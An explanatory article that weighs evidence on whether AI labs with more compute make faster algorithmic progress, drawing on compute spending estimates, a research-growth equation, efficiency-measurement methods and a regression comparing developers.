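# Do AI labs with more compute make faster algorithmic progress? The evidence

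## How compute could speed up algorithmic research

Compute means computing power, both the specialised chips in data centres and the calculations they perform. AI labs, the companies that build the largest AI models, have very unequal amounts of it. In 2025 Anthropic, a leading American lab, spent more than ten times as much on compute as the Chinese labs MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on the industry. Labs also differ in their algorithms, the methods they use to turn chips and data into a working model. Some forecasts assume that the lab or country with the most compute will improve its algorithms fastest.

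If more compute speeds up algorithmic research, a lab with more chips may extend its lead once AI systems do the research themselves, because it can run more of these automated researchers and more of their experiments. American controls on chip exports would also slow Chinese research, as well as limiting the size of Chinese models.

### What a lab does with its chips

The best-known use of compute is the final training run. A language model consists of billions of numbers, which chips adjust step by step during training, first until the model predicts text well and later until it answers questions or writes code well. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train one released model. Running the model to answer users after release, called inference, also takes compute.

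Much of the rest goes to research. Before a final run, labs test ideas at various sizes, generate artificial training data and train models that they never release, according to Denain and Wu (2026) in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. Denain and Wu estimate that final runs took 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, spent on R&D compute in 2024. The shares at MiniMax and Z.ai were 22.6% and 12.3%, on far smaller budgets of $141 million and $216 million. These are shares of spending, and experiments probably account for a somewhat smaller share of the actual computation because they tend to leave chips idle more often than final runs do.

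Research compute, the part that goes to experiments, doesn't necessarily rise and fall with training compute. Epoch AI found that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor GPT-4.5, in a year when the company's R&D compute spending was on course to rise from about $5 billion to about $9 billion. Judging OpenAI's research effort by the size of its final training runs would therefore have wrongly suggested that it was shrinking.

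Dean and Larsen (2026), who want labs to publish a breakdown of their compute, list several smaller items in that breakdown in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, including monitors against misuse, idle chips and internal inference. Internal inference is growing quickly, as labs now run their own models as programmers and research assistants. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months (cited in Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*). This compute provides labour rather than experiments, which makes the division between chips and staff less clear than it was.

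### An idea on its way into a model

Suppose a researcher proposes a new way for a model to use earlier words in a text. Writing the code may take days. To test the change, the researcher trains two small models, one with it and one without, each using perhaps a thousandth of the compute of a final run. One comparison is weak evidence, because a new method often needs different settings from the old one, so the researcher has to train more small models.

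If the change still looks good, researchers test it on larger models, where many changes fail. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described innovations that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale" (quoted in Anson Ho's 2026 essay for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*). Other changes fail at small scale but work at large scale. Ho points out that training a model to reason at length before it answers would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. Somebody could have had the idea then, but would have needed a much larger model to show that it worked. Changes that pass the larger tests are then tested together with the other changes planned for the next model before the final run.

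A hypothetical example shows how scarce compute can slow research. Suppose testing an idea takes twenty runs at a thousandth of the final run's compute, five at a hundredth and one at a tenth. Together these use 0.17 of the final run's compute, and the largest test accounts for more than half of that. A lab whose monthly research compute equals one final run can fully test about six such ideas a month. A lab with a tenth of that compute, aiming at a model of the same size, needs about seven weeks to test one. Its researchers can still do plenty of small runs, but they have to wait for the large ones or skip them and risk the final run on a method they have never seen work at scale.

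In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) express the number of informative experiments a lab can run as its research compute divided by its training compute, multiplied by a factor for how well small runs predict large ones. If runs a thousandth of the size predict reliably, that factor is 1,000. A lab whose research compute and training compute grow at the same rate can therefore run no more informative experiments than before, even with many more chips. More efficient algorithms do not increase the number either, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and the final run by the same proportion.

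Given this ratio, a lab with a tenth of the research compute can test as many ideas as a richer competitor if it trains models a tenth of the size. But it learns which methods work at that size, and those results may not hold for frontier models. How serious a handicap this is depends on how many important innovations show their benefits only in large models.

### Better models and better algorithms

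Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods and data that lets a model reach the same performance with less training compute. Suppose a lab needs 10^25 operations to train a model that scores 70% on some exam. A year later, with cleaner data and a better design, it needs only 2.5 × 10^24 operations to reach the same score, so its algorithms have become four times as efficient. If the lab uses the full 10^25 operations with the new methods, it gets a model as good as the old methods would have produced with 4 × 10^25. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, so the new model's effective compute is 4 × 10^25 operations.

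Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or a factor of about 2.5 a year. Calling such gains "algorithmic" is a little misleading, because a good part of them may come from better training data rather than cleverer mathematics.

These terms help separate two claims that people often confuse. The first, which hardly anyone disputes, is that more compute trains better models. If a second lab uses the same improved methods on 10^26 operations, it has an effective compute of 4 × 10^26 and a better model, without having better algorithms. The second claim is that more compute helps labs find better algorithms sooner. This requires the second lab's larger research budget to lead it to methods that the first lab does not yet have. If those methods are another 2.8 times as efficient, the second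 lab's effective compute is 1.1 × 10^27, about 28 times that of the first lab. A factor of ten in that lead comes from the larger training run. A ranking of models by test score mixes both factors, so a lab with more compute would top it even if its research compute had never helped it find anything.

The two factors can't always be separated, because some innovations are scale-dependent, meaning that they save more compute the larger the model. Ho's essay for Epoch AI gives the example of the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, and the LSTM, an older design that it replaced. In small experiments, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an LSTM at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. A lab that scaled up a Transformer over that range would seem to have made rapid algorithmic progress, even though its researchers had discovered nothing new.

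### The research equation

Economists have a standard way to describe how research effort turns into better technology, which goes back to a model that Charles Jones published in 1995. Whitfill and Wu apply it to AI labs in this form:

dA/dt = θ · A^φ · R^λ

Here, A is the quality of a lab's algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the inverse of the training compute needed for a given capability, so A doubles when the compute needed halves. The rate at which A rises is dA/dt. R is the lab's research input, which combines compute and labour, and θ is a constant for how productive research is in general. The exponent λ is at most 1. If it is below 1, doubling research input at a given moment less than doubles the rate at which A rises, for instance because people duplicate one another's work.

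The exponent φ (phi) describes how past progress affects later progress. If φ is 1, a lab with a fixed research input improves its algorithms by the same percentage every year. If φ is below 1, the percentage shrinks as the algorithms get better, because researchers have already used the easier ideas. Economists have found φ below 1 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, and Cunningham and colleagues cite studies suggesting that the same is true of software and AI.

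That leaves the blend. Researchers without chips cannot tell their good ideas from their bad ones, and chips are of no use until somebody has an idea to test, as Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, notes. A simple formula with this property is

R = compute^0.45 × labour^0.55

The exponents are Ryan Greenblatt's informed guess from Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (2026), used here as an illustration. The formula also assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between researchers and compute (a measure of how easily one can replace the other), and that value is disputed.

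If one of two otherwise identical labs had ten times the research compute but the same staff, its research would be 10^0.45, or about 2.8, times as fast, with λ at 1. Doubling the compute would increase its speed by 37%. To become ten times as fast, the lab would need ten times the researchers as well as ten times the compute. Greenblatt considers compute exponents from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible. Tenfold compute would double research speed at 0.3 and multiply it by five at 0.7. He also estimates that better algorithms account for about two thirds of AI progress and larger training runs for the rest. If so, making research 2.8 times as fast would make overall progress about 2.2 times as fast, provided that training runs kept growing at their old pace.

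### A lead in level and a lead in speed

According to the equation, a lab with ten times the compute of its competitor improves its algorithms 2.8 times as fast when the two labs' algorithms are equally good. Their algorithms do not stay equally good, so the equation does not imply that the lab will keep improving 2.8 times as fast year after year. Data showing no such lasting difference would therefore not refute the idea that compute speeds up algorithmic research.

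To see what happens, divide both sides of the equation by A. This gives the growth rate of algorithm quality, the proportional improvement per year:

growth rate = θ · R^λ / A^(1−φ)

More research input raises the growth rate. When φ is below 1, better existing algorithms lower it. Let the rich lab have research input R₁ and the poor lab R₂, with both inputs growing but the ratio R₁/R₂ constant. From equal algorithms, the rich lab at first improves faster by the factor (R₁/R₂)^λ. But as it pulls ahead, it has to look for harder ideas than the poor lab does, and its advantage in growth melts away. The two growth rates become equal once

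A₁/A₂ = (R₁/R₂)^(λ/(1−φ))

If the lead were any larger than this, the rich lab's algorithms would improve more slowly than the poor lab's, and the lead would shrink. So the ratio of their algorithm quality settles towards a constant, and their rates of improvement converge. The rich lab's extra compute keeps its algorithms ahead, but they improve faster than the poor lab's only while the lead is still growing.

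The size of the lead depends on the exponent λ/(1−φ), which Cunningham and colleagues call the return to R&D. They show that under steady growth it equals the growth rate of algorithm quality divided by the growth rate of research input. They very roughly estimate it at about 1 by assuming that both triple each year. Inputs could plausibly grow about that fast, since OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI, roughly three times its 2025 budget.

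The table follows two imaginary labs with these values (λ = 1 and φ = 0). Both start with an algorithm quality of 1, and the rich lab has 2.8 times the other's research input throughout.

| Years since the start | Poor lab's algorithm quality | Rich lab's algorithm quality | Rich lab's lead | Rich lab's growth rate relative to the poor lab's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.0× | 2.8× |
| 1 | 3 | 6.6 | 2.2× | 1.27× |
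| 2 | 9 | 23.5 | 2.6× | 1.08× |
| 3 | 27 | 74.3 | 2.8× | 1.02× |

After two years, the growth rates are too close to distinguish with any existing data, even though compute has the same effect on research as it did at the start. Someone who compared only the yearly rates of improvement would wrongly conclude that research compute is useless.

The lead can also be measured in time. If algorithms improve threefold a year, a lab whose algorithms are 2.8 times as good is about eleven months ahead. That is how long the poor lab needs to raise its own research input 2.8-fold, regardless of how productive research is. If algorithms instead improved tenfold a year, which is Ho's best guess for recent progress, while inputs still tripled, the rich lab's algorithms would be nearly nine times as good, but the poor lab would still be about eleven months behind. A short, steady lag between labs is therefore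 compatible with a strong effect of compute, as long as every lab's inputs grow quickly.

*From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (2026), a study of growth in whole economies, also finds that a larger flow of research input changes the path and eventual level of technology but not its long-run growth rate. This result assumes that φ is below 1 and that the ratio of inputs stays constant. At φ = 1, better algorithms no longer make the next improvement harder, and the rich lab would improve 2.8 times as fast indefinitely. A lab that keeps adding research compute faster than its competitors can also keep growing faster than they do. A change in how research works can also change the long-run growth rate. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) shows, in a model of the same family, that progress speeds up permanently if research comes to depend more on capital such as computers, without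 too great a loss in what scientists contribute.

Observers of the race between American and Chinese labs have seen roughly constant gaps. Ho, in Epoch AI's essay on the compute-poor labs, weakly guesses that the capability gap has held steady because the overall compute gap has changed little over time. The research equation predicts this pattern, but the pattern would also appear if compute did nothing for research and the compute-rich labs simply trained larger models. Telling these explanations apart requires controlling for training compute and then testing whether labs with more research compute have better algorithms.

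## Measuring a lab's research compute and its algorithmic progress

Testing whether labs with more compute make faster algorithmic progress requires measuring each lab's research compute and the quality of its algorithms. Labs rarely publish either. Outsiders estimate research compute from company accounts, electricity figures and press reports, and algorithm quality from test scores and estimates of training compute. Some of the errors in these estimates are as large as the differences between labs.

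### How many chips each lab uses

The easiest quantity to estimate is the number of chips a lab uses, whether it owns or rents them. Labs use different kinds of chips, so Epoch AI converts them all into the equivalent number of H100s, a common Nvidia chip. Its central estimates for December 2025 are 1.74 million for OpenAI, 1.58 million for Google DeepMind, 1.19 million for Anthropic, 1.0 million for Meta Superintelligence Labs and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI, the maker of the Grok models. These labs are compute-rich, meaning they are at the top of the range of total compute. With a million H100s, a lab could do dozens of GPT-4-sized training runs at once.

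Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates OpenAI's chip count from the 1.9 gigawatts of computing capacity that the company disclosed for the end of 2025. It assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling at the time, and calculates how many such chips that much power could run. As a check, it converts OpenAI's reported cloud spending of $16.3 billion into chips at rental prices. This gives 1.64 million chips, very close to the power-based estimate.

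Capacity and spending give different estimates of Anthropic's compute relative to OpenAI's. An OpenAI memo to investors put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about 75% of OpenAI's. But Anthropic reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute in 2025, only 42% as much as OpenAI. Epoch AI suggests several reasons for the mismatch. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and it relies heavily on Amazon's and Google's chips, which may be cheaper than Nvidia's. OpenAI's memo may also be wrong or biased. So although these are two of the best-documented labs in the industry, the ratio of their compute is uncertain by almost a factor of two.

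The date of the count also matters. OpenAI's fleet grew from the equivalent of about 386,000 H100s to 1.74 million during 2025. If it grew at a constant percentage rate, the average over the year was about 900,000, roughly half the December figure. The research behind a model released that autumn was therefore done on a much smaller fleet than the one counted at year-end.

Spending has kept rising since. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You of Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter. That is more than the $8.945 billion it spent in the whole first half of the year, according to the company filing reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*. In all of 2023, Anthropic spent $433 million. Josh You estimates that its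 spending is growing about fourfold a year, against threefold for OpenAI. At those rates, Anthropic's spending rises by about a third each year relative to OpenAI's. That change is small compared with the gap between both companies and compute-poor labs, which have roughly a tenth of the top labs' compute or less.

### From total compute to research compute

Financial data is unusually good for two of the compute-poor labs, MiniMax and Z.ai, which both listed on the stock market in January 2026 and had to publish detailed accounts. Epoch AI compared these accounts with press reports on Anthropic's finances, which are less certain.

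| Company | Period | R&D compute | Inference compute | R&D share of compute spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

When the Chinese labs' figures are scaled up to a full year, Anthropic spent about 11 times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, but only about 7 times as much on R&D compute. A lab with few customers can use nearly all its chips for research, so comparing total compute exaggerates the research gap, here by about half.

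Total compute can also misstate how fast research compute is growing. OpenAI's reported cloud spending rose 2.4-fold between 2024 and 2025, from $6.8 billion to $16.3 billion, while its R&D compute spending was on course to rise only 1.8-fold. Serving users took up much of the increase. Using OpenAI's total compute to measure its research input would make each dollar of research seem to have become less productive, because the total includes money spent on serving users.

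R&D compute still includes final training runs. Subtracting the shares that Denain and Wu estimated for those runs leaves about $4.5 billion of research compute for OpenAI in 2024, $189 million for Z.ai and $109 million for MiniMax. OpenAI's research compute was roughly 24 times Z.ai's and 41 times MiniMax's, but these ratios are imprecise because the figures cover different periods. Outsiders don't have comparable figures for most other labs, including Google DeepMind.

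A dollar buys different amounts of computation at different labs. Anthropic's chips may be cheaper than OpenAI's, and a Chinese lab that rents Nvidia chips abroad may pay a different price from an American lab with a long contract. Labs also differ in how fully they use their chips.

Anthropic has begun to publish some of this information. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) reports that safety research took about 6% of the company's AI R&D compute between 13 and 20 July. That leaves up to 94% for work on more capable models, although the figure does not separate experiments from final runs, and one week may not be typical. In *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of the proposal, Park (2026) writes that to check such numbers, outsiders would need the category definitions and the chance to rerun Anthropic's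 automatic sorting on a random sample. If other labs published a split between experiments, final runs and inference, and let outsiders check it this way, most of the guesswork above would be unnecessary.

### The gap between the United States and China

Comparisons between countries are rougher still, because a country's chips are not all in its AI labs. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre. Horinger is one of the largest in China, so the difference is a good indication of how far apart China and the US are in building large data centres.

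Data-centre capacity is a poor measure of the gap in research compute. SpaceX rents some of its capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google, so the size of its largest site doesn't show how much compute any one lab has for research. A count of Chinese data centres also leaves out some of the compute Chinese labs use, because, as Epoch AI points out, they can rent chips through the cloud or obtain smuggled ones. Financial accounts like those of MiniMax and Z.ai are better evidence because they record what the labs paid for compute, wherever the chips were.

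Epoch AI finds that the gap in training compute between leading American and Chinese models has grown, though not dramatically. But the best models are not always the ones with the most training compute. Grok 3 and Grok 4 on the American side, and probably ByteDance's Doubao Pro on the Chinese side, used a lot of training compute relative to their capabilities. The gap in training compute is also weak evidence of the gap in research compute.

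### How outsiders measure efficiency

Algorithmic progress is harder to measure than compute because an algorithm has no price or power rating. Researchers usually pick a fixed level of performance and track how the compute needed to reach it changes over time.

An analyst picks a score on a test and lists the models that reached it, with their release dates and training compute. The analyst drops most of them because an earlier model had already reached the score with less compute, then fits a line to the rest, plotting compute on a logarithmic scale against release date. The slope of the line gives the factor by which the required compute falls each year.

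Suppose the first model to score 70% on a science exam used 2 × 10^25 operations in January 2024. A second model reached the same score with 5 × 10^24 a year later, and a third with 1.25 × 10^24 the year after that. The compute needed to reach that score fell fourfold each year. This method doesn't separate the causes of the decline, so the estimate includes gains from better post-training (the later stages of training) as well as from better designs and data.

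One difficulty is that tests wear out. GPT-2 would get nothing right on a hard mathematics test, and a 2026 model gets almost everything right on an easy one, so no single test can compare them. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, dealt with this by placing models and tests on the same scale. They assumed that the score of a model m on a test b follows the formula

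score(m, b) = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

where C_m is the capability of the model, D_b is the difficulty of the test, and α_b describes how sharply scores on that test rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the difficulty of a test scores 50%. Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, choosing the capabilities and difficulties that best reproduced the actual scores. Models that never took the same test thereby became comparable, as long as other models linked the tests they did take. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's continuously updated scale of model capability, uses the same approach with different units.

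On the original scale, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, and the best models improved by about 0.55 units a year. The top ten were within about 0.2 units of each other, or roughly four months of progress at that rate. When labs are this close, the choice of tests can affect their order, because a lab gets a higher overall score if its priorities match the mix of tests. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its overall capability predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which involves images. Google's Gemini models showed the opposite pattern.

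### Estimates from 3x to 60x a year

Published estimates of the speed of algorithmic progress vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) is the source of the standard older estimate. It analysed hundreds of language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a gain of about 3x a year. Ho and colleagues' 2025 study, which used a capability scale and newer models, put the gain at about 6x a year.

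The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. The paper applies the record-setter method to models from 2023 to 2025. Its author took training compute from Epoch AI and capability from an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, and fitted a separate line for each capability level. The median slope is 16x a year. A mean weighted by the author's judgement is about 60x, which means that the required compute halves every two months. The author expected about 20x for the following year, with an 80% chance that the true figure would lie between 2x and 200x.

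Part of the disagreement is about what to count. The 2024 study covered only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text. Since then, labs have trained models to reason at length before answering. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that this change improved models about as much as ten times the pretraining compute would have, although it also made them more expensive to run. A tenfold gain spread over two years multiplies annual progress by about three. That alone would raise 3x to more than 6x, even if labs found ordinary improvements no faster.

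The older estimate may be too high. Larger models have also tended to use better methods, so it is hard to tell how much of their performance came from size. Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Parker Whitfill that correcting for this could reduce the total gain over the period by about a factor of ten, which would make the yearly rate about 2x.

The larger difference, between 6x and 60x, depends on who is making the progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in compute needed to match a capability some lab has already reached, while frontier progress is the improvement in the leading labs' methods. Catch-up can be much faster because followers know the goal is reachable and can often copy how the leader reached it. They can also avoid any compute the leader wasted on the first attempt.

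The main objection to MIRI's result is that two models drive it, Meta's Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, which both used very large amounts of compute for their scores. Waste in an early model can make later progress look faster than it was. Suppose the first model to reach some level used five times as much compute as a careful lab would have needed at the time. Six months later, another lab reaches that level with a twentieth of the first model's compute. The line through the two models shows a 20-fold improvement in half a year, or 400-fold a year. But methods improved only fourfold in those six months, or 16-fold a year, and the other factor of five came from avoiding the first lab's waste.

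The slower estimates, along with Ho's more recent guess of about tenfold a year, are a better guide to whether research compute helps labs find better methods, because a careless first model adds noise to that measurement. A catch-up rate should still include compute wasted on a careless first model if the question is how soon a compute-poor lab can match today's best model. For that question, it doesn't matter whether the follower saves compute through a new idea or by avoiding a competitor's mistake. The median of 16x is also less sensitive than the mean to a few very steep lines.

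All of these rates describe the industry as a whole rather than individual labs. Estimating one lab's rate requires at least two of its models with reliable compute figures, preferably tested in the same way. Few labs have such models, and the labs that have them release models at irregular intervals, so one good or bad model can change the estimated rate a great deal.

### Improvements that grow with scale

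The calculations so far assume that a better method saves the same proportion of compute in a small model as in a large one. This assumption does not hold for scale-dependent innovations, such as the change from the LSTM to the Transformer.

Gundlach and colleagues tested how common such innovations are. They started with ablations, in which they took a small modern Transformer and replaced one component at a time with an older version. The components included the way it encodes word order and the optimiser (the rule that adjusts the model's numbers during training). They then measured how much more compute the model needed to predict text equally well. For most components, the older version required less than twice as much compute.

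The gains also overlapped. The modern design would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM if the separate effects multiplied, but when Gundlach and colleagues tested the whole package, it was only 7.9 times as efficient. Adding generous allowances for better data, better ways of splitting text into pieces, and mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the model for each word, brought the total to about 76 times. The 2024 study's estimate of progress between 2012 and 2023 was a factor of 22,000.

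To find the missing factor of almost 300, they trained the same designs at different sizes. They compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM and with an early Transformer that lacked the components added since 2017. The two Transformers improved with compute at nearly the same pace, so the newer components saved about the same proportion of compute at every size. The LSTM fell further behind as compute increased. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern Transformer to reach a low level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. Ho's essay gives slightly different figures for the same comparison.

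A second innovation of this kind concerns how labs divide training compute between a larger model and more text. In 2020, researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase into model size. In 2022, a DeepMind team showed that model and data should grow in proportion, which is now called Chinchilla scaling after the model they used to demonstrate it. The two recipes give similar results for small models. The 2022 recipe saves more compute as training runs get larger, but the saving is still below tenfold across most of the range that labs use today.

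Gundlach and colleagues then extrapolated to 1.3 × 10^22 operations, a typical figure for notable models in 2023. At that scale, the change from LSTMs to early Transformers accounts for a 352-fold gain and Chinchilla scaling for another 3.7-fold. Components whose gains do not depend on scale, including mixture-of-experts designs, contribute a further 2.6-fold after an adjustment for overlap. The total gain is about 3,360-fold, or 2.1x a year, and the two scale-dependent innovations account for 88% of it in logarithmic terms. At 10^16 operations, total progress over the same period might be only 20-fold, less than the improvement in hardware.

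This is a long extrapolation from experiments whose largest Transformer had 29 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), so small errors in the measured slopes become large ones at 10^22. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers and very little time on LSTMs, so better LSTM settings might narrow the gap. The study stops in 2023, before reasoning models. Still, the experiments directly showed the LSTM falling further behind with scale, and an earlier study of speech models found the same.

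When a method's efficiency advantage grows with compute, a lab that trains larger models can appear to make algorithmic progress without inventing anything. Suppose a published method makes training ten times as efficient as an older method at 10^22 operations, and the advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute. A smaller lab and a larger lab both adopt it. The smaller lab trains two models in a row at 10^22 operations, while the larger lab goes from 10^22 to 10^24. Measured against the old method, the smaller lab's efficiency stays at 10 and the larger lab's rises from 10 to 40. The larger lab seems to have made its algorithms four times as good, even though it used the same published method for both models.

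Apparent growth in efficiency can disappear when models are measured against a more recent method. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers of growing size. Their efficiency rises by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at twice that of an ordinary modern Transformer throughout. A fair comparison of two labs therefore has to test their methods at the same scale, or at least against the same up-to-date reference.

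Gundlach and colleagues suggest that some methods may do harm at small scale and help only in large models, so only labs that can run large experiments would discover them. Such scale-dependent innovations are a reason to think that research compute matters, but they also make outside evidence for this unreliable, because a lab that runs large experiments usually also has large final training runs.

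### What a threefold error does

Every efficiency estimate divides by training compute, which closed labs seldom disclose. A common rule for estimating the compute of an ordinary pretraining run is to multiply the number of parameters in use by the number of training tokens (words or pieces of words) and by six. If outsiders believe a model uses 300 billion parameters and was trained on 50 trillion tokens, they get 9 × 10^25 operations. If the model really uses 100 billion parameters, the true figure is 3 × 10^25, a third of their estimate.

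Suppose a lab trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations, but outsiders estimate that it used 9 × 10^25. If a second lab would need 9 × 10^25 operations to match the model, the first lab's methods are three times as efficient, but outsiders would conclude that the two labs' methods are equally efficient. The faster algorithms improve, the less time that threefold lead represents.

| Estimate | Gain per year | Progress hidden by a threefold error |
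|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolation for 2012 to 2023 | 2.1x | 18 months |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | about 3x | 12 months |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | about 6x | 7 months |
| MIRI, median | 16x | 5 months |
| MIRI, weighted mean | 60x | 3 months |

Under the older estimate, the mistake cancels a full year of progress. Even with the newer estimates, it is about as large as the few-month gaps between leading models.

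Errors in compute estimates distort growth rates less when they stay the same over time. If outsiders estimate the compute of all of a lab's models at three times the true value, they get its level of efficiency wrong but its rate of improvement right. If they are right about one model but three times too high on its successor a year later, a real gain of 3x looks like no progress. If they are three times too high on the first model and right about its successor, the same gain looks like 9x.

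The record-setter method also favors models whose compute has been underestimated, because it picks the model with the least estimated compute at each level. As more labs release models each year, such an error is more likely to set a record, which makes progress seem faster than it is.

Errors also affect some labs more than others. Labs that release their models' weights usually also publish the number of parameters, and many report the amount of training text, so outsiders can estimate their training compute fairly well. Most of the compute-rich American labs publish neither figure for their best models. In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that public estimates of its models' training compute had typically been too high, which meant outsiders had been underestimating the efficiency of a compute-rich lab. Such errors make research compute look less useful than it is.

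In the earlier illustration, a lab with ten times its competitor's research compute ends up with algorithms 2.8 times as good. A threefold error in the estimate of one lab's training compute could hide that lead, or make a lead of similar size appear where none exists.

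## How much labs differ in efficiency once training compute is accounted for

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) is the most direct comparison so far of how efficiently labs use training compute. It covers 809 language models released from October 2022 to March 2025 and splits each model's test score into parts due to its training compute, its release date and the company that made it. If a company's models score higher than their compute and release date predict, the company has a "secret sauce", which could be better methods, data or engineering.

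### The regression

The scores come from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. Scores can't rise above 100%, so a straight line fits them badly. Mertens and colleagues therefore convert each score into log-odds. If a model gets a share y of the questions right, after a correction for lucky guesses, its log-odds are ln(y/(1 − y)). This is 0 for a score of 50%, negative below that and positive above it. They then fit the equation

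ln(y_i / (1 − y_i)) = β₀ + β_c · log₁₀(c_i) + δ_t + ν_j + ε_i

to every model i, where j is its developer and t the period of its release.

Training compute c_i is calculated by the usual rule of six times parameters times tokens, and β_c is the gain in log-odds from a tenfold increase in compute. δ_t captures progress that all developers shared, such as published methods, and takes one value for each of three periods of roughly nine months to a year. ν_j is the developer effect. Ten well-known companies each have their own, and all other developers are grouped as small, medium or large. ε_i is whatever the equation can't explain about a single model. The constant β₀ is the baseline for a small developer in the first period.

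The estimate of β_c is 0.79, so for the same developer and period, ten times the training compute would take a model from 20% to 36%, or from 50% to 69%.

### Turning a developer effect into a compute factor

A developer effect in log-odds is hard to picture, but it can be expressed as compute. Suppose a developer's effect is ν. A small developer could get the same gain by multiplying its training compute by some number M, as long as β_c · log₁₀(M) = ν. Solving for M gives

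M = 10^(ν/0.79)

The compute factor is the number of times more compute the small developer would need to match the other's score. Dividing DeepSeek's effect of 0.282 by 0.79 gives 0.36, and 10^0.36 is a factor of 2.3. The same calculation for Microsoft, whose effect is 1.407, gives 10^1.78, or a factor of 60.5 before rounding. The study thus implies that Microsoft used training compute 26 times as efficiently as DeepSeek.

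Mertens and colleagues also fitted the equation to only the larger half of the ten companies' models. The table shows the factors calculated from each set of coefficients.

| Developer | All models, relative to small developers | Large models only, relative to Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | 0.00005 |
| Microsoft | 60.5 | 9.5 |
| 01.AI | 23 | 4.2 |
| xAI | 13 | 52 |
| OpenAI | 10 | 31 |
| Anthropic | 8.7 | 18 |
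| Qwen (Alibaba) | 7.0 | 1.3 |
| Google | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| Meta | 4.8 | 1 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 7.4 |

Labs rank very differently in the two columns. Nvidia is the most efficient developer in one and extremely inefficient in the other. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are in the middle of the full ranking but lead among large models. Even in the full sample, the effects for these three labs and DeepSeek are not statistically different from zero. The rough 95% range for OpenAI's factor is 0.2 to about 550.

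The uncertainty is largest for the labs with the largest models because their effects depend heavily on the slope β_c. Suppose a lab's models use 1,000 times the compute of a small developer's and score 3.2 higher in log-odds. If the slope is 0.79, compute accounts for 2.4 of the difference and the lab's compute factor is about 11. If the slope is 0.6, which is within one standard error of the estimate, compute accounts for 1.8 and the factor is over 200. No single slope fits both the smaller and larger models from these companies. Mertens and colleagues found a slope of 1.10 among the smaller ones and 0.47 among the larger ones.

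A better way to find the slope is to compare models of different sizes that a lab trained with the same recipe. Ho and colleagues did this with Meta's first two Llama families and got similar slopes (0.18 and 0.20 on their capability scale).

### Scale, shared progress and differences within a lab

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the performance of the best models to training compute. They compare the top models of the first and last periods, Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, and GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. The log-odds of the score rose by 2.5 between the two. Greater compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the change of developer 0.3, while an effect specific to GPT-4.5 subtracted 1.3. This negative effect means that GPT-4.5 scored much lower than an OpenAI model of its estimated size should have.

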